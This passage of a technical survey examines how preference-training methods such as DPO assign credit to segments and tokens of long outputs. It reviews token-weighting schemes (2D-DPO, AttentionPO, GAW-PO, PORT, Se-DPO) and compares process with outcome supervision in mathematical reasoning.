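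That version suits judges who reject any report with a fatal error, such as an invented source. Every segment of a report that such a judge accepts is free of fatal errors, but most segments of a rejected report may be clean too. The inherited label "chosen" is therefore reliable but "rejected" is not, a different pattern of error from the sum model's. The independence assumption is doubtful for reports, though, since one writer produces all the segments and each depends on those before it.

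In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption. They wanted to recover the reward for each step of an agent's behavior from a score for the whole sequence. In their model, the judge has a hidden state, a kind of memory of what has happened so far, and the reward for a step depends on both this memory and the step itself. In one task, an agent earns a reward for reaching a treasure only if it has already collected a key, so the same step can earn different rewards in different sequences.

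A model that takes history into account can predict the total score accurately and still give individual steps the wrong credit. One experiment trained several networks on computed scores for the key task. A network that scored each step independently and added up the results had an average squared error of 7.76 in predicting the total, while three networks with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. But the network with the lowest error on totals had an error of 0.010 on step rewards, almost the same as the 0.011 of the network without memory and well above the best network's 0.001. It had learned to predict totals without having to produce step rewards during training.

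Early and colleagues also swapped some of the scores between sequences to imitate careless judges. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the scores before the best network did as badly as the network without memory did on perfect data. For these tasks, ignoring history was at least as harmful as heavy label noise. But the tasks were built to depend on history and the labels were exact numerical scores, so the result is weak evidence of how often human preferences between reports depend on interactions between their parts.

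Even a model with memory can assign an error to the wrong segment. In report B, it would probably assign the error to the conclusion, because the contradiction appears only there. But if 60% was the right figure, the mistake was in the middle of the report.

### Regret or summed reward

A related assumption is that people judge a segment by adding up the good and bad things in it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people pay more attention to how good the decisions were. In one of its examples, a clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall but ends before the car hits it. A second clip shows the car avoiding a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because only the scrape is penalized, but most people would prefer the second.

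Their alternative measure is regret, which compares a segment with the best that anyone could have done from the same starting point:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{rewards in the segment} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

Here $V^*$ is the total reward still available if every later decision is optimal. A segment with no mistakes has zero regret, even if it starts from a hopeless position. Similarly, the ideal credit for a segment in DPO is a change in value.

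To test the two measures, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and asked them to compare short clips of a van's route. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. This means the typical probability assigned to a person's actual choice was roughly 54% with summed reward and 57% with regret. Regret did better, but neither measure predicted individual choices well.

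The measures agree on two complete reports written for the same prompt. Knox and colleagues show that the measures always give the same preferences when both sequences start in the same state and run to the end, and each action has only one possible result. Writing text meets the last condition because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text. The measures can disagree once a trainer cuts the reports into segments.

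If B loses to A because of its opening, B's middle is also labeled "rejected", even though it may have less regret than A's middle. A model trained on such labels would learn to avoid a skillful recovery from a bad start.

When a trainer checks inherited labels by asking people to compare segments, people who judge by regret may contradict labels that correctly reflect what each segment added to the total. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the harm from interpreting such preferences as sums of reward. Giving both segments the same preceding text removes part of the ambiguity because the value of the starting point then cancels out of the comparison, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows.

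### The closest published case

No published experiment seems to have split long outputs by position, given each piece the whole output's label, and compared the result with DPO on the whole outputs. The closest work is Kachroo and colleagues' HiPO, which applies separate losses to a restated question, a chain of reasoning and a final answer.

Kachroo and colleagues label each part of a preferred answer as preferred over the same part of the rejected one. They expect this to be true, but nobody checked it part by part. GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers into three parts and was told to keep the originally preferred answer at a higher quality than the other, which may have made the labels more accurate than they would have been for the original text. The parts also have matching functions, so the method compares reasoning with reasoning. Cutting two reports every 8,000 tokens offers neither advantage.

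Averaged over the five benchmarks, Qwen scored 53.7% after the last stage of HiPO and 49.2% after plain DPO, while Llama scored 43.7% after HiPO and 43.9% after DPO. Training on one part at a time also gave mixed results. Compared with the untrained models, training on only the restated question raised Qwen's average by 4.5 points and lowered Llama's by 2.0. Training on only the reasoning raised Qwen's average by 1.0 point and Llama's by 1.6.

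Training on the final answer alone lowered Llama's average by 2.1 points, and it lowered Qwen's too. Misattribution could be the cause, because the inherited label penalizes answers that follow correctly from bad reasoning. Truncation could also be the cause, because the answer came last and the 512-token limit may have cut some answers short. The experiment can't separate these explanations or show how much copying the labels hurt performance.

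### Tests for misattribution

A trainer can check the labels before training by swapping segments. The trainer replaces the middle of report A with the middle of report B and asks the judge to compare the hybrid with B. If A had won and the hybrid wins about as easily, A's middle contributed little to the verdict. If the hybrid wins more easily, A's middle was worse than B's and its "chosen" label is wrong. Repeating this over a few hundred pairs gives an error rate for each position. However, the hybrid may contradict itself, and the judge may penalize it for the mismatch. As a control, the trainer can replace A's middle with a paraphrase that drops its links to the surrounding text, and measure how much that alone hurts the report in the comparison with B.

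Resampling measures a segment's effect without leaving seams in the text, because the model continues from what is already there. The trainer has the model write several new endings from the start of the segment and several more from its end, then compares the average quality of the two sets. If a segment of the winning report makes the endings worse, the label it inherited is wrong.

Testing the harm directly requires training a model. In the simplest test, the trainer plants a known defect, such as a misquoted source, in one segment of a winning report and checks that the report still wins. After training on split reports, the trainer compares the model's log-ratios for the clean and defective versions of the segment, given the same preceding text, and counts misquotations in new reports. But whole-output DPO would also reward a defect that appeared only in winners, so this test can't show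 how much of the harm comes from splitting.

A better version adds the defect before the judge sees the reports and keeps the judge's verdict. In one dataset, the defect goes into reports at random. In another, it goes mostly into reports that were already stronger, with a minority placed at random. One model trains on separate segments with inherited labels, and another trains on complete reports through exact accumulation. If the simple model is right, both methods should reduce misquotations on the first dataset. On the second, exact accumulation should still reduce them if there are enough pairs, but training on separate segments should make them more common.

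## Can token and segment weights correct the credit?

DPO pushes every token of a report in the direction of the verdict with the same coefficient. A trainer can limit the harm from a wrong label by pushing harder on some tokens than on others. Let $a_{w,t}$ be a weight for the token at position $t$ of the chosen text, and $a_{l,t}$ a weight for the token at that position of the rejected text. With $h_{w,t}$ and $h_{l,t}$ as the tokens' log-ratios, the weighted DPO loss is

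$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\log\sigma(\beta m_a), \qquad m_a = \sum_t a_{w,t}\,h_{w,t} - \sum_t a_{l,t}\,h_{l,t}$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary DPO. If the trainer treats the weights as constants, a token's coefficient becomes $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_a)$ times its weight. All tokens in a segment share the segment's weight, and a weight of zero removes the segment from the loss.

Suppose the misquotations in report A's opening have a weight of 0.2 and the analysis that won the comparison has a weight of 2. Training still makes the misquotations more likely, but they get a tenth of the weight that the analysis gets. All the methods below use weights of zero or more, so whether a passage is made more or less likely still depends on the verdict on the whole report. Such weights can remove the effect of a wrong label but can't reverse the label, whereas the segment labels in the video study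 did.

A weight also changes which policy minimizes the loss. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this loss from an objective that penalizes drift from the reference model more heavily at high-weight tokens. Each update changes a high-weight token's log-ratio more, but each unit of that log-ratio also adds more to the margin, so a smaller total change is enough to make the loss small.

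With token weights, the DPO derivation is only approximate, because a weighted sum of token log-ratios is not the log-ratio of a complete text and the normalizing terms no longer cancel exactly. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) call their weighted loss in *GAW-PO* a surrogate for this reason. The main support for any set of weights therefore has to be evidence that they emphasize the right tokens.

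### Scores from an outside judge

In 2D-DPO, the weights come from a judge that scores each sentence. This adds information about the pair that the verdict doesn't contain. Li and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They split both answers into sentences.
2. GPT-4 scores every sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, with a separate prompt for each aspect.
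3. A weighted average turns the five scores into one. Correctness counts for 40%, helpfulness for 30% and the others for 10% each.
4. If the shorter answer has $N$ sentences, they select the $N$ highest-scoring sentences of the chosen answer and the $N$ lowest-scoring ones of the rejected answer.
5. They pair the best chosen sentence with the worst rejected one, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Each pair gets its own loss.

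With $h(y_{w,k})$ and $h(y_{l,k})$ as the log-ratios of the two sentences in pair $k$, and $r_{w,k}$ and $r_{l,k}$ as their weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{2D}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_{w,k}\,h(y_{w,k}) - r_{l,k}\,h(y_{l,k})\,]\big)$$

The published code converts a score $s$ to $1 + s/4$ and divides by the average over the selected sentences of that answer. Here is what this does to two answers of three sentences each, with scores of 4, 3 and 1 in the chosen answer and 3, 2 and 0 in the rejected one:

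| Pair | Chosen sentence: score | Weight | Rejected sentence: score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.05 | 2 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.24 |

The weights on the chosen side are sensible, but those on the rejected side are reversed. Li and colleagues want the better parts of a rejected answer to receive smaller updates, yet the code gives the best rejected sentence the largest weight. Only the selection step protects good sentences in a rejected answer, and it drops nothing when the two answers have the same number of sentences. In that case, the third pair trains the model to prefer a sentence scored 1 to one scored 3. Because each pair has its own loss, a model that correctly prefers the higher-scored sentence gets a larger update from that pair.

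Li and colleagues trained two models and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a model judge rates from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 25.1 | 30.7 | 7.31 |
| | DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 7.28 |
| | Sentence scores, helpfulness only | 29.8 | 31.1 | 7.31 |
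| | Sentence scores, five aspects | 30.3 | 31.5 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 25.4 | 27.1 | 7.25 |
| | DPO | 25.9 | 31.7 | 7.20 |
| | Sentence scores, helpfulness only | 26.7 | 31.8 | 7.34 |
| | Sentence scores, five aspects | 27.0 | 32.1 | 7.44 |

The five-aspect version beat DPO in all six comparisons, but only slightly. Its gains on Arena-Hard are about one point, with 95% intervals of roughly two points either way. The method also changes the weights, the choice of sentences and the use of separate losses all at once. A run with the same sentence pairs and equal weights would have shown what the weights contribute.

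The scores are better supported than the gains. Five people reviewed each of 500 annotations, and a majority accepted GPT-4's score in 85% of cases for completeness, 87% for helpfulness, 95% for correctness and 99% for safety. No other method here that follows the same loss has a sizable human check of its weight source. The check shows that GPT-4 can usually tell a good sentence from a bad one in a chat answer, but it doesn't show that the good sentences decided the verdict.

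### Weights from a second model

Scoring every sentence takes a lot of work. A 24,000-token report has perhaps 1,000 sentences and would need 5,000 scores. SePO and TIS-DPO get weights from trained models instead.

Yang and colleagues introduced SePO in the study in which they had GPT-4 score individual tokens. They first train a model with ordinary DPO on part of the data and use its token log-ratios as scores. The final training uses only the tokens these scores select, in effect giving the others a weight of zero. TIS-DPO, which Aiwei Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares the probabilities from two models, one steered toward good answers and the other toward bad ones. Prompts can steer the models, or the trainer can run DPO twice, the second time with the labels swapped. A token in the chosen answer gets more weight if the model steered toward good answers gives it a much higher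 probability than the other model does.

When the second model comes from DPO, its scores add no new judgment on any pair. They can still bring in patterns from other pairs, but they may also repeat the first model's mistakes. Dutulescu and colleagues retrained TIS-DPO on their own data, and it averaged 41.3% over 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for DPO at the same learning rate.

### The model's own attention

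AttentionPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, needs no second model. The idea is that a model asked to compare two answers will attend most to the tokens that matter for the comparison. It works like this:

1. The reference model reads a prompt that contains the question and both answers, and has to reply with a single letter for the better one. The prompt doesn't reveal the label.
2. In the model's last layer, the trainer records how much attention runs from the position of the verdict to each token in the answers, averaged over the layer's attention heads. A second run with the answers in the opposite order corrects for position, and the trainer averages the two.
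3. Language models tend to attend heavily to the first token of a text whatever it is. Here the first token drew 8 to 13% of an answer's total, so it gets the average weight instead.
4. The trainer scales the weights so that they average 1 within each answer, then trains with the weighted loss.

Leaving aside the correction for the first token, the weight of a token with attention $A_t$ in an answer of $|y|$ tokens is

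$$a_t = |y|\,\frac{A_t}{\sum_q A_q}$$

These weights are very uneven. In the chosen answers used for one of the models, which averaged 269 tokens, the token with the most attention received 12% of it on average. A token with that share in an answer of that length counts about 33 times as much as under DPO. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the error from their approximate derivation, but the bound grows with the largest deviation of any weight from 1. With deviations of this size, the bound is uninformative unless every token's log-ratio stays below about 0.00003.

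In one model, the tokens with the highest average weights were mostly words such as "True", "No", "Neutral" and "Positive". In the other, negations such as "doesn't" were also prominent. These words often determine whether an answer is right, but a model about to give a verdict might also attend to them because they resemble verdicts. Huang and colleagues didn't test the weights on answers with known errors, and they note that researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's output.

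Such a test would need errors in winning answers as well as losing ones. A judge comparing reports A and B should attend to A's misquotations, since they count against it. If A wins anyway, that attention gives the misquotations high weights, and training raises their probability more than DPO would. Attention measures how much a token matters to the comparison, but a good weight for the chosen text must also depend on whether the token helped.

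On benchmarks, AttentionPO did much better than DPO in some comparisons and slightly worse in others. The paper's headline gain of 40 points on Arena-Hard is measured against the untrained model.

| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on examples | DPO | 22.9 | 17.7 | 6.54 | 38.5 |
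| | AttentionPO | 21.6 | 20.2 | 6.52 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 49.0 | 44.7 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| | AttentionPO | 60.8 | 58.3 | 7.19 | 52.1 |

The 11-point gain on Arena-Hard came with answers 26% longer than those of the DPO model. The DPO models were checkpoints from an earlier study, so settings other than the weights may differ.

Swapping the attention-based weights between models gives better evidence that the attention carries information. Training the weaker model with attention from the stronger one raised its Arena-Hard score from 49.7% to 58.2%. Training the stronger model with attention from the weaker one lowered its score from 52.1% to 45.7%, below the plain DPO score.

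Huang and colleagues also tried weighting larger pieces of text. They asked the model to divide each answer into parts and rate each part's importance from 1 to 5. The model often failed to reproduce the text accurately, and only about 10,000 of 60,000 pairs were usable. Training on those pairs for five epochs instead of one still gave 58.0% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 61.4% on Arena-Hard. Token-level detail may therefore not be essential, which is encouraging for weighting the segments of a long report.

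### Gradients and batch statistics

Dutulescu and colleagues start from a different question, which is whether penalizing a token in the rejected answer would undo what the model learns from the chosen one. If reports A and B both state the same correct figure, DPO pushes it up in A and down in B. GAW-PO detects such conflicts by comparing gradients. It leaves all weights in the chosen answer at 1 and computes, for each rejected token,

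$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t, g_{\text{all}}\rangle\big), \qquad a_{l,t} = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_q |s_q|}\right)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient that would make the rejected token more likely, $g_{\text{pair}}$ is the combined gradient for the chosen answer in the same pair, and $g_{\text{all}}$ is the average of these chosen-answer gradients over the dataset. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two gradients point the same way. A token whose gradient points the same way as those of the chosen answers gets a smaller penalty. Since the fraction lies between −1 and 1, all weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The worst error therefore gets at most 2.7 times the penalty of the least penalized token, and every rejected token gets a smaller penalty than under DPO.

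In the main comparison, which used a $\beta$ of 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 42.0% over 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 41.0%. But GAW-PO's learning rate was five times as high, and the two methods performed similarly at this $\beta$ when the rates were equal. GAW-PO's advantage appeared at much smaller values of $\beta$. At 0.002, DPO lost almost all its performance, while GAW-PO reached 47.8%.

In two control runs, giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights, scored 45.7%, and random weights scored 44.5%. Most of the recovery therefore came from roughly halving the penalty on rejected text. Weighting tokens selectively added another 2.1 points, and more than half of that average gain came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where it raised the score from 62.4% to 75.4%. Correct and incorrect code often share most of their text, so it makes sense that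 selective penalties help there.

Dutulescu and colleagues also show the weights next to lists of known errors, but for only three answers. In a chemistry question, the word fragment "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. In another answer, the opening tokens of an invented drug combination received high weights and the tokens that completed it low ones. This matches the theory that credit should fall where a mistake begins. An error rate over a few hundred answers would make the evidence much stronger.

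PORT, a method for unreliable labels, uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the current batch. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, rank these probabilities from 0 to 1 and compare the chosen and rejected tokens at the same position. With $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ as their ranks, both tokens get the weight

$$a_t = 1.5\,e^{-0.3\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})}$$

Zhu and colleagues give a position less weight when the rejected token is more probable than the chosen one, which they take as a sign of a wrong label. In their theory, the weight should be smaller where the label is unreliable and the gradient is large. The rank difference is a rough substitute for a measure that combines the two, and its correlation with that measure is 0.45.

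When the chosen and rejected labels of 30% of pairs were swapped at random, PORT raised LLaMA2-7B's win rate on a set of instructions from 56.8% under DPO to 67.6%. This is good evidence that PORT is robust to wrong verdicts, but it doesn't test whether PORT finds the bad passage in a report that deserved to win. Token 5,000 of report A and token 5,000 of report B have no particular relation to each other, so it's hard to see why their ranks would locate a bad passage. The weights also all lie between 1.1 and 2.0, so some of the gain may come from the higher overall weight.

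### Credit learned during training

Every weight described so far, except PORT's, is fixed before the final training run begins. Zhao and colleagues argue that weights should change as the model learns, and their method, Se-DPO, derives them from the log-ratios during training.

They treat a token's implicit reward as a noisy measurement, $\hat r_t = r_t^* + \varepsilon_t$, where $r_t^*$ is the true reward and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has variance $v_t$. If the noise is independent between tokens, a margin with credits $c_t$ has variance $\sum_t c_t^2 v_t$. They look for the credits that minimize this variance while keeping the total signal, $\sum_t c_t |r_t^*|$, fixed. Setting the derivative to zero, with $\lambda$ as the multiplier for the constraint, gives

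$$2c_t v_t = \lambda\,|r_t^*| \quad\Rightarrow\quad c_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{v_t}$$

The largest credits should go to tokens whose rewards are both strong and reliable. Neither quantity is observable, so Zhao and colleagues use the size of the current implicit reward, $|\hat r_t|$, in place of the true one. For the noise they use the reference model's entropy $H_t$, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token. The procedure is:

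1. For the first 4% of training steps, use plain DPO, because all log-ratios start at zero.
2. After that, compute $|\hat r_t|$ and $H_t$ for every token in both answers.
3. Feed the two numbers into a small neural network with 16 hidden units, which returns a raw credit.
4. Divide by the average raw credit in the answer, so that the final credits average 1.
5. Use the credits as weights in the DPO loss, and update both the model and the small network to reduce that loss.

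The absolute value causes the same problem as attention. Suppose the model has learned from other pairs that misquotations are bad, so a misquotation in report A has a strongly negative log-ratio. The absolute value of that log-ratio is large, so the misquotation tends to get a large credit, and because A won, training makes the misquotation more likely. The small network can't correct this because it is not given the sign of the log-ratio. It is also trained only to lower the preference loss, without any judgments on tokens.

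Zhao and colleagues describe a large credit as a looser penalty for drift, while Huang and colleagues describe a large weight in the same loss as a stricter one. Zhao and colleagues' formula for the reward multiplies the log-ratio by the token's penalty, which supports Huang and colleagues' description.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the credits change a lot during training. In a separate run, they compared the fifth of tokens with the highest credit early in training with the top fifth at the end. Only 33.6% of the tokens were in both groups, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When tokens were ranked by the raw size of the implicit reward in ordinary DPO, the overlap was 56%.

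They conclude that fixed weights become outdated, but the early credits may have been noise, since the log-ratios were still close to zero. Their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because they froze the credits at the end of the 4% warm-up. On Llama-3-8B, the frozen credits raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate only from 40.8% to 41.2%. A fairer comparison would take the credits from a finished run and hold them fixed while retraining from the start.

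The full method had larger effects. The table shows scores under DPO and then under Se-DPO, with raw win rates for AlpacaEval 2. ArmoRM and PairRM are the reward models used to choose the winning and losing answers.

| Model and annotator | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 → 47.2 | 30.4 → 42.6 | 8.0 → 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 50.6 | 36.2 → 43.3 | 8.2 → 6.9 |
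| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 → 34.2 | 23.2 → 28.8 | 7.9 → 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 44.4 | 26.4 → 29.6 | 8.0 → 7.9 |

Longer answers explain at most part of the gain. In the second row, Se-DPO's answers were 21% longer than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was 9 points higher. Training took only 7% more time in a test on the 3-billion-parameter model.

The fall in MT-Bench scores on the larger model is more worrying, because both scores were below the untrained model's 7.9. In the PairRM run, Se-DPO scored above 9 on writing, roleplay, science and humanities, but 4.6 on coding, 4.5 on reasoning and 3.9 on maths. Better credit should help most on these problems, where one wrong step can spoil an answer. Zhao and colleagues give no matching breakdown for DPO, so the size of any loss in these categories is unknown.

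They also looked at which tokens received high credit in sample answers. In code, variable names got more credit than comment markers. Character names got high credit in stories, and line breaks sometimes did in poems, which is reasonable for poetry. This analysis doesn't test whether credit goes to known mistakes.

### Why TDPO is different

Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO), which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, sounds like another way to divide credit, but it controls drift instead. It adds two terms to the ordinary margin $m$:

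$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m - D(y_l) + D(y_w)\,]\big), \qquad D(y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two models' predictions for every possible next token, not just the one in the text. The loss rises if the trained model drifts far from the reference along the rejected answer. A second version, TDPO2, scales down the added terms and blocks the gradient through $D(y_w)$, so that training doesn't encourage drift along the chosen answer.

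The sums count all positions equally, and each token's log-ratio still has a weight of 1, so TDPO can't treat a misquotation differently from the sound analysis beside it. TDPO also scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard when other researchers tested it. Li and colleagues measured 25.9% for TDPO and 29.4% for DPO with Qwen2-7B, and Huang and colleagues measured 41.0% and 54.0% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

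### Weights for a report that doesn't fit

All these experiments used short texts, and there is only limited evidence that the weights fall on the right tokens or segments. The table also lists what a trainer must have access to in order to compute the weights.

| Method | Check on the weights | Training texts | Needed to compute the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2D-DPO | People reviewed 500 annotations | Chat answers | A score for each sentence, then a ranking over the whole answer |
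| AttentionPO | List of the highest-weighted tokens | At most 2,048 tokens; answers averaged 235 to 366 | Both complete answers in one prompt |
| GAW-PO | Three answers with known errors | Pairs of at most 2,048 tokens | Gradient of the complete chosen answer |
| PORT | Swapped verdicts on whole pairs | Chat answers | Preceding text and the other tokens in the batch |
| Se-DPO | Inspection of sample answers | Chat answers | Preceding text and the answer's average credit |

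AttentionPO would need about 48,000 tokens in one prompt to compare reports A and B. It uses only two forward passes, so it may be feasible where training is not, but the weights are of little use for text that the trainer then cuts off. GAW-PO needs more memory because it runs a backward pass through the whole chosen report. A trainer who can do that for a 24,000-token report has already overcome much of the memory problem.

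Running AttentionPO or Se-DPO separately on each segment would avoid the need to view the whole report, but it would also remove differences in credit between segments. Suppose the middle third of report A deserves 70% of the credit. If the weights are scaled to average 1 over the whole report, tokens in the middle third would have a mean weight of 2.1, and the rest 0.45. If the trainer instead scales the weights to average 1 within each segment, all three segments get the same total. The weights can then move credit around within the middle third but can't give it more credit than the other two.

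Se-DPO can keep those differences if the trainer processes the report in pieces and carries the earlier text forward. For a report of $T$ tokens with raw credits $\tilde c_t$, the weighted log-ratio is

$$T\,\frac{\sum_t \tilde c_t h_t}{\sum_t \tilde c_t}$$

The program can compute the two sums segment by segment and divide at the end, much as exact accumulation adds up the ordinary margin. Token scores from a second model also depend only on the preceding text, so SePO and TIS-DPO could work the same way. In each case, exact accumulation handles outputs longer than the training window, and the weights only adjust the credit.

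2D-DPO comes closest to working without the full margin, because each pair of sentences has its own loss and the judge can score the sentences before training. The trainer still has to supply the text before each sentence, because even a perfect weight can't replace missing context.

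## Is it better to judge each part than the finished output?

Token weights can change how strongly a verdict encourages or discourages a passage, but they can't turn one into the other. A judge who reads report A section by section can mark the misquotations in its opening as bad even though A won. This method, called process supervision, adds information that the verdict on the whole report doesn't contain, but it takes more work because someone has to judge every part. The evidence that it is worth the extra work is fairly strong for training judges of mathematics and much weaker for long writing.

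### Two results from mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared outcome and process supervision on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. The outcome-supervised models learned only from whether the final answer was right, while the process-supervised models imitated complete human solutions. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a trained judge picked one. The final-answer error is the percentage of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error is the percentage of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a wrong step.

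| Solutions learned from | Picked by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Outcome-trained judge | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained judge | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Step-trained judge | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Process supervision barely changed how often the answer was right, but the reasoning behind right answers was sounder. The measurements of reasoning errors are noisy, though. The 11.4% error rate would be 4.8% if both human raters had to agree on an error and 18.0% if one was enough.

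The outcome-trained judge was nearly as good as the step-trained one, and it seems to have learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. The two judges are also harder to compare because the step-trained one started as a copy of the outcome-trained one and then learned from only 1,560 labeled solutions.

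The following year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clear advantage for process supervision. They used GPT-4 and the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, and people labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A judge trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from newly released science and maths exams, it did so for 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome-trained judge and 61.3% for a majority vote.

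Those two judges had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner test with smaller models. They replaced the human labelers with the large step-trained judge and trained small judges on the same solutions, with either step labels or one label per solution. The judges trained on step labels did better at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The step labels stopped at the first wrong step, so both kinds of label gave the same information about a correct solution, and the whole advantage came from locating the first error. Most attempts at hard problems contain an error, so a judge learns little from a label that only marks an attempt as wrong.

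The two studies may not conflict. Lightman and colleagues point out that in their data a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and Uesato's step-trained judge had only about 10,000 step labels. Neither result settles the question for someone training a writer, however. Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels produce a better judge, but they did not use reinforcement learning against that judge to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not show whether a better judge leads to a better writer.

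Human step labels have since lost much of their practical appeal. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on ProcessBench, which tests how well they find the first wrong step in a maths solution. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on Lightman's published labels scored 56.5 out of 100. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a smaller, newer chat model not trained as a judge, scored 63.8, and GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 with only a prompt.

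### A theorem in favor of outcomes

In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 showed that a model could learn to reason well directly from outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether step labels had ever been necessary. They consider a sequence $\tau$ of $H$ steps. At step $t$ the writer is in state $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$, which earns a reward. With process supervision the trainer sees every reward, and with outcome supervision only the total, $R$. The trainer can still estimate the step rewards by least squares, choosing the reward function whose totals fit best:

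$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \big(r(\tau) - R\big)^2, \qquad r(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration. The theorem limits how far wrong the fitted function can be about any policy $\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C_{\text{sa}}(\pi) = \max_{t,\,s_t,\,a_t} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\text{data}}(s_t,a_t)}$$

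$J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that $\pi$ earns, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average that the fitted function predicts, $n$ is the number of labeled sequences, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. $d$ is the probability of reaching a state and taking an action there. $C_{\text{sa}}$ therefore measures coverage and is large if $\pi$ often does something that is rare in the data.

The theorem assumes that the total reward is a sum of step rewards and lies between 0 and 1, that the true reward function belongs to $\mathcal{R}$, and that the sequences are independent samples from one policy. Earlier analyses usually needed a stronger kind of coverage, $C_{\text{traj}}$. It compares the probabilities of complete sequences instead of single steps, and can be exponentially larger.

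Coverage of single steps is enough, which is surprising because errors can cancel. A fitted function that overrates every opening and underrates every ending by the same amount still gets every total right. But if many different openings lead to the same state, and many endings follow from it, the totals can be right only if the error in the opening depends on that state alone. This kind of error is potential-based shaping, which changes the credit for each step without changing which policy is best. The theorem therefore guarantees a good policy, but not the right credit for each part.

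"No harder up to polynomial factors" still allows a large practical difference. In this bound, the data needed for a given accuracy grow with $H^3$, which is 27 if each of a report's three segments counts as a step and about 14 trillion if each of its 24,000 tokens does. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a much tighter bound, in which outcome supervision adds only a single factor of $H$. Lightman's finding that step labels do better on the same solutions is compatible with either bound.

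Both theorems concern a fixed dataset. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own data, and proves that outcome feedback is again enough when coverage is good. It also gives a problem with only two steps in which outcome feedback needs a number of samples exponential in $d$, the number of dimensions of the reward function. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy.

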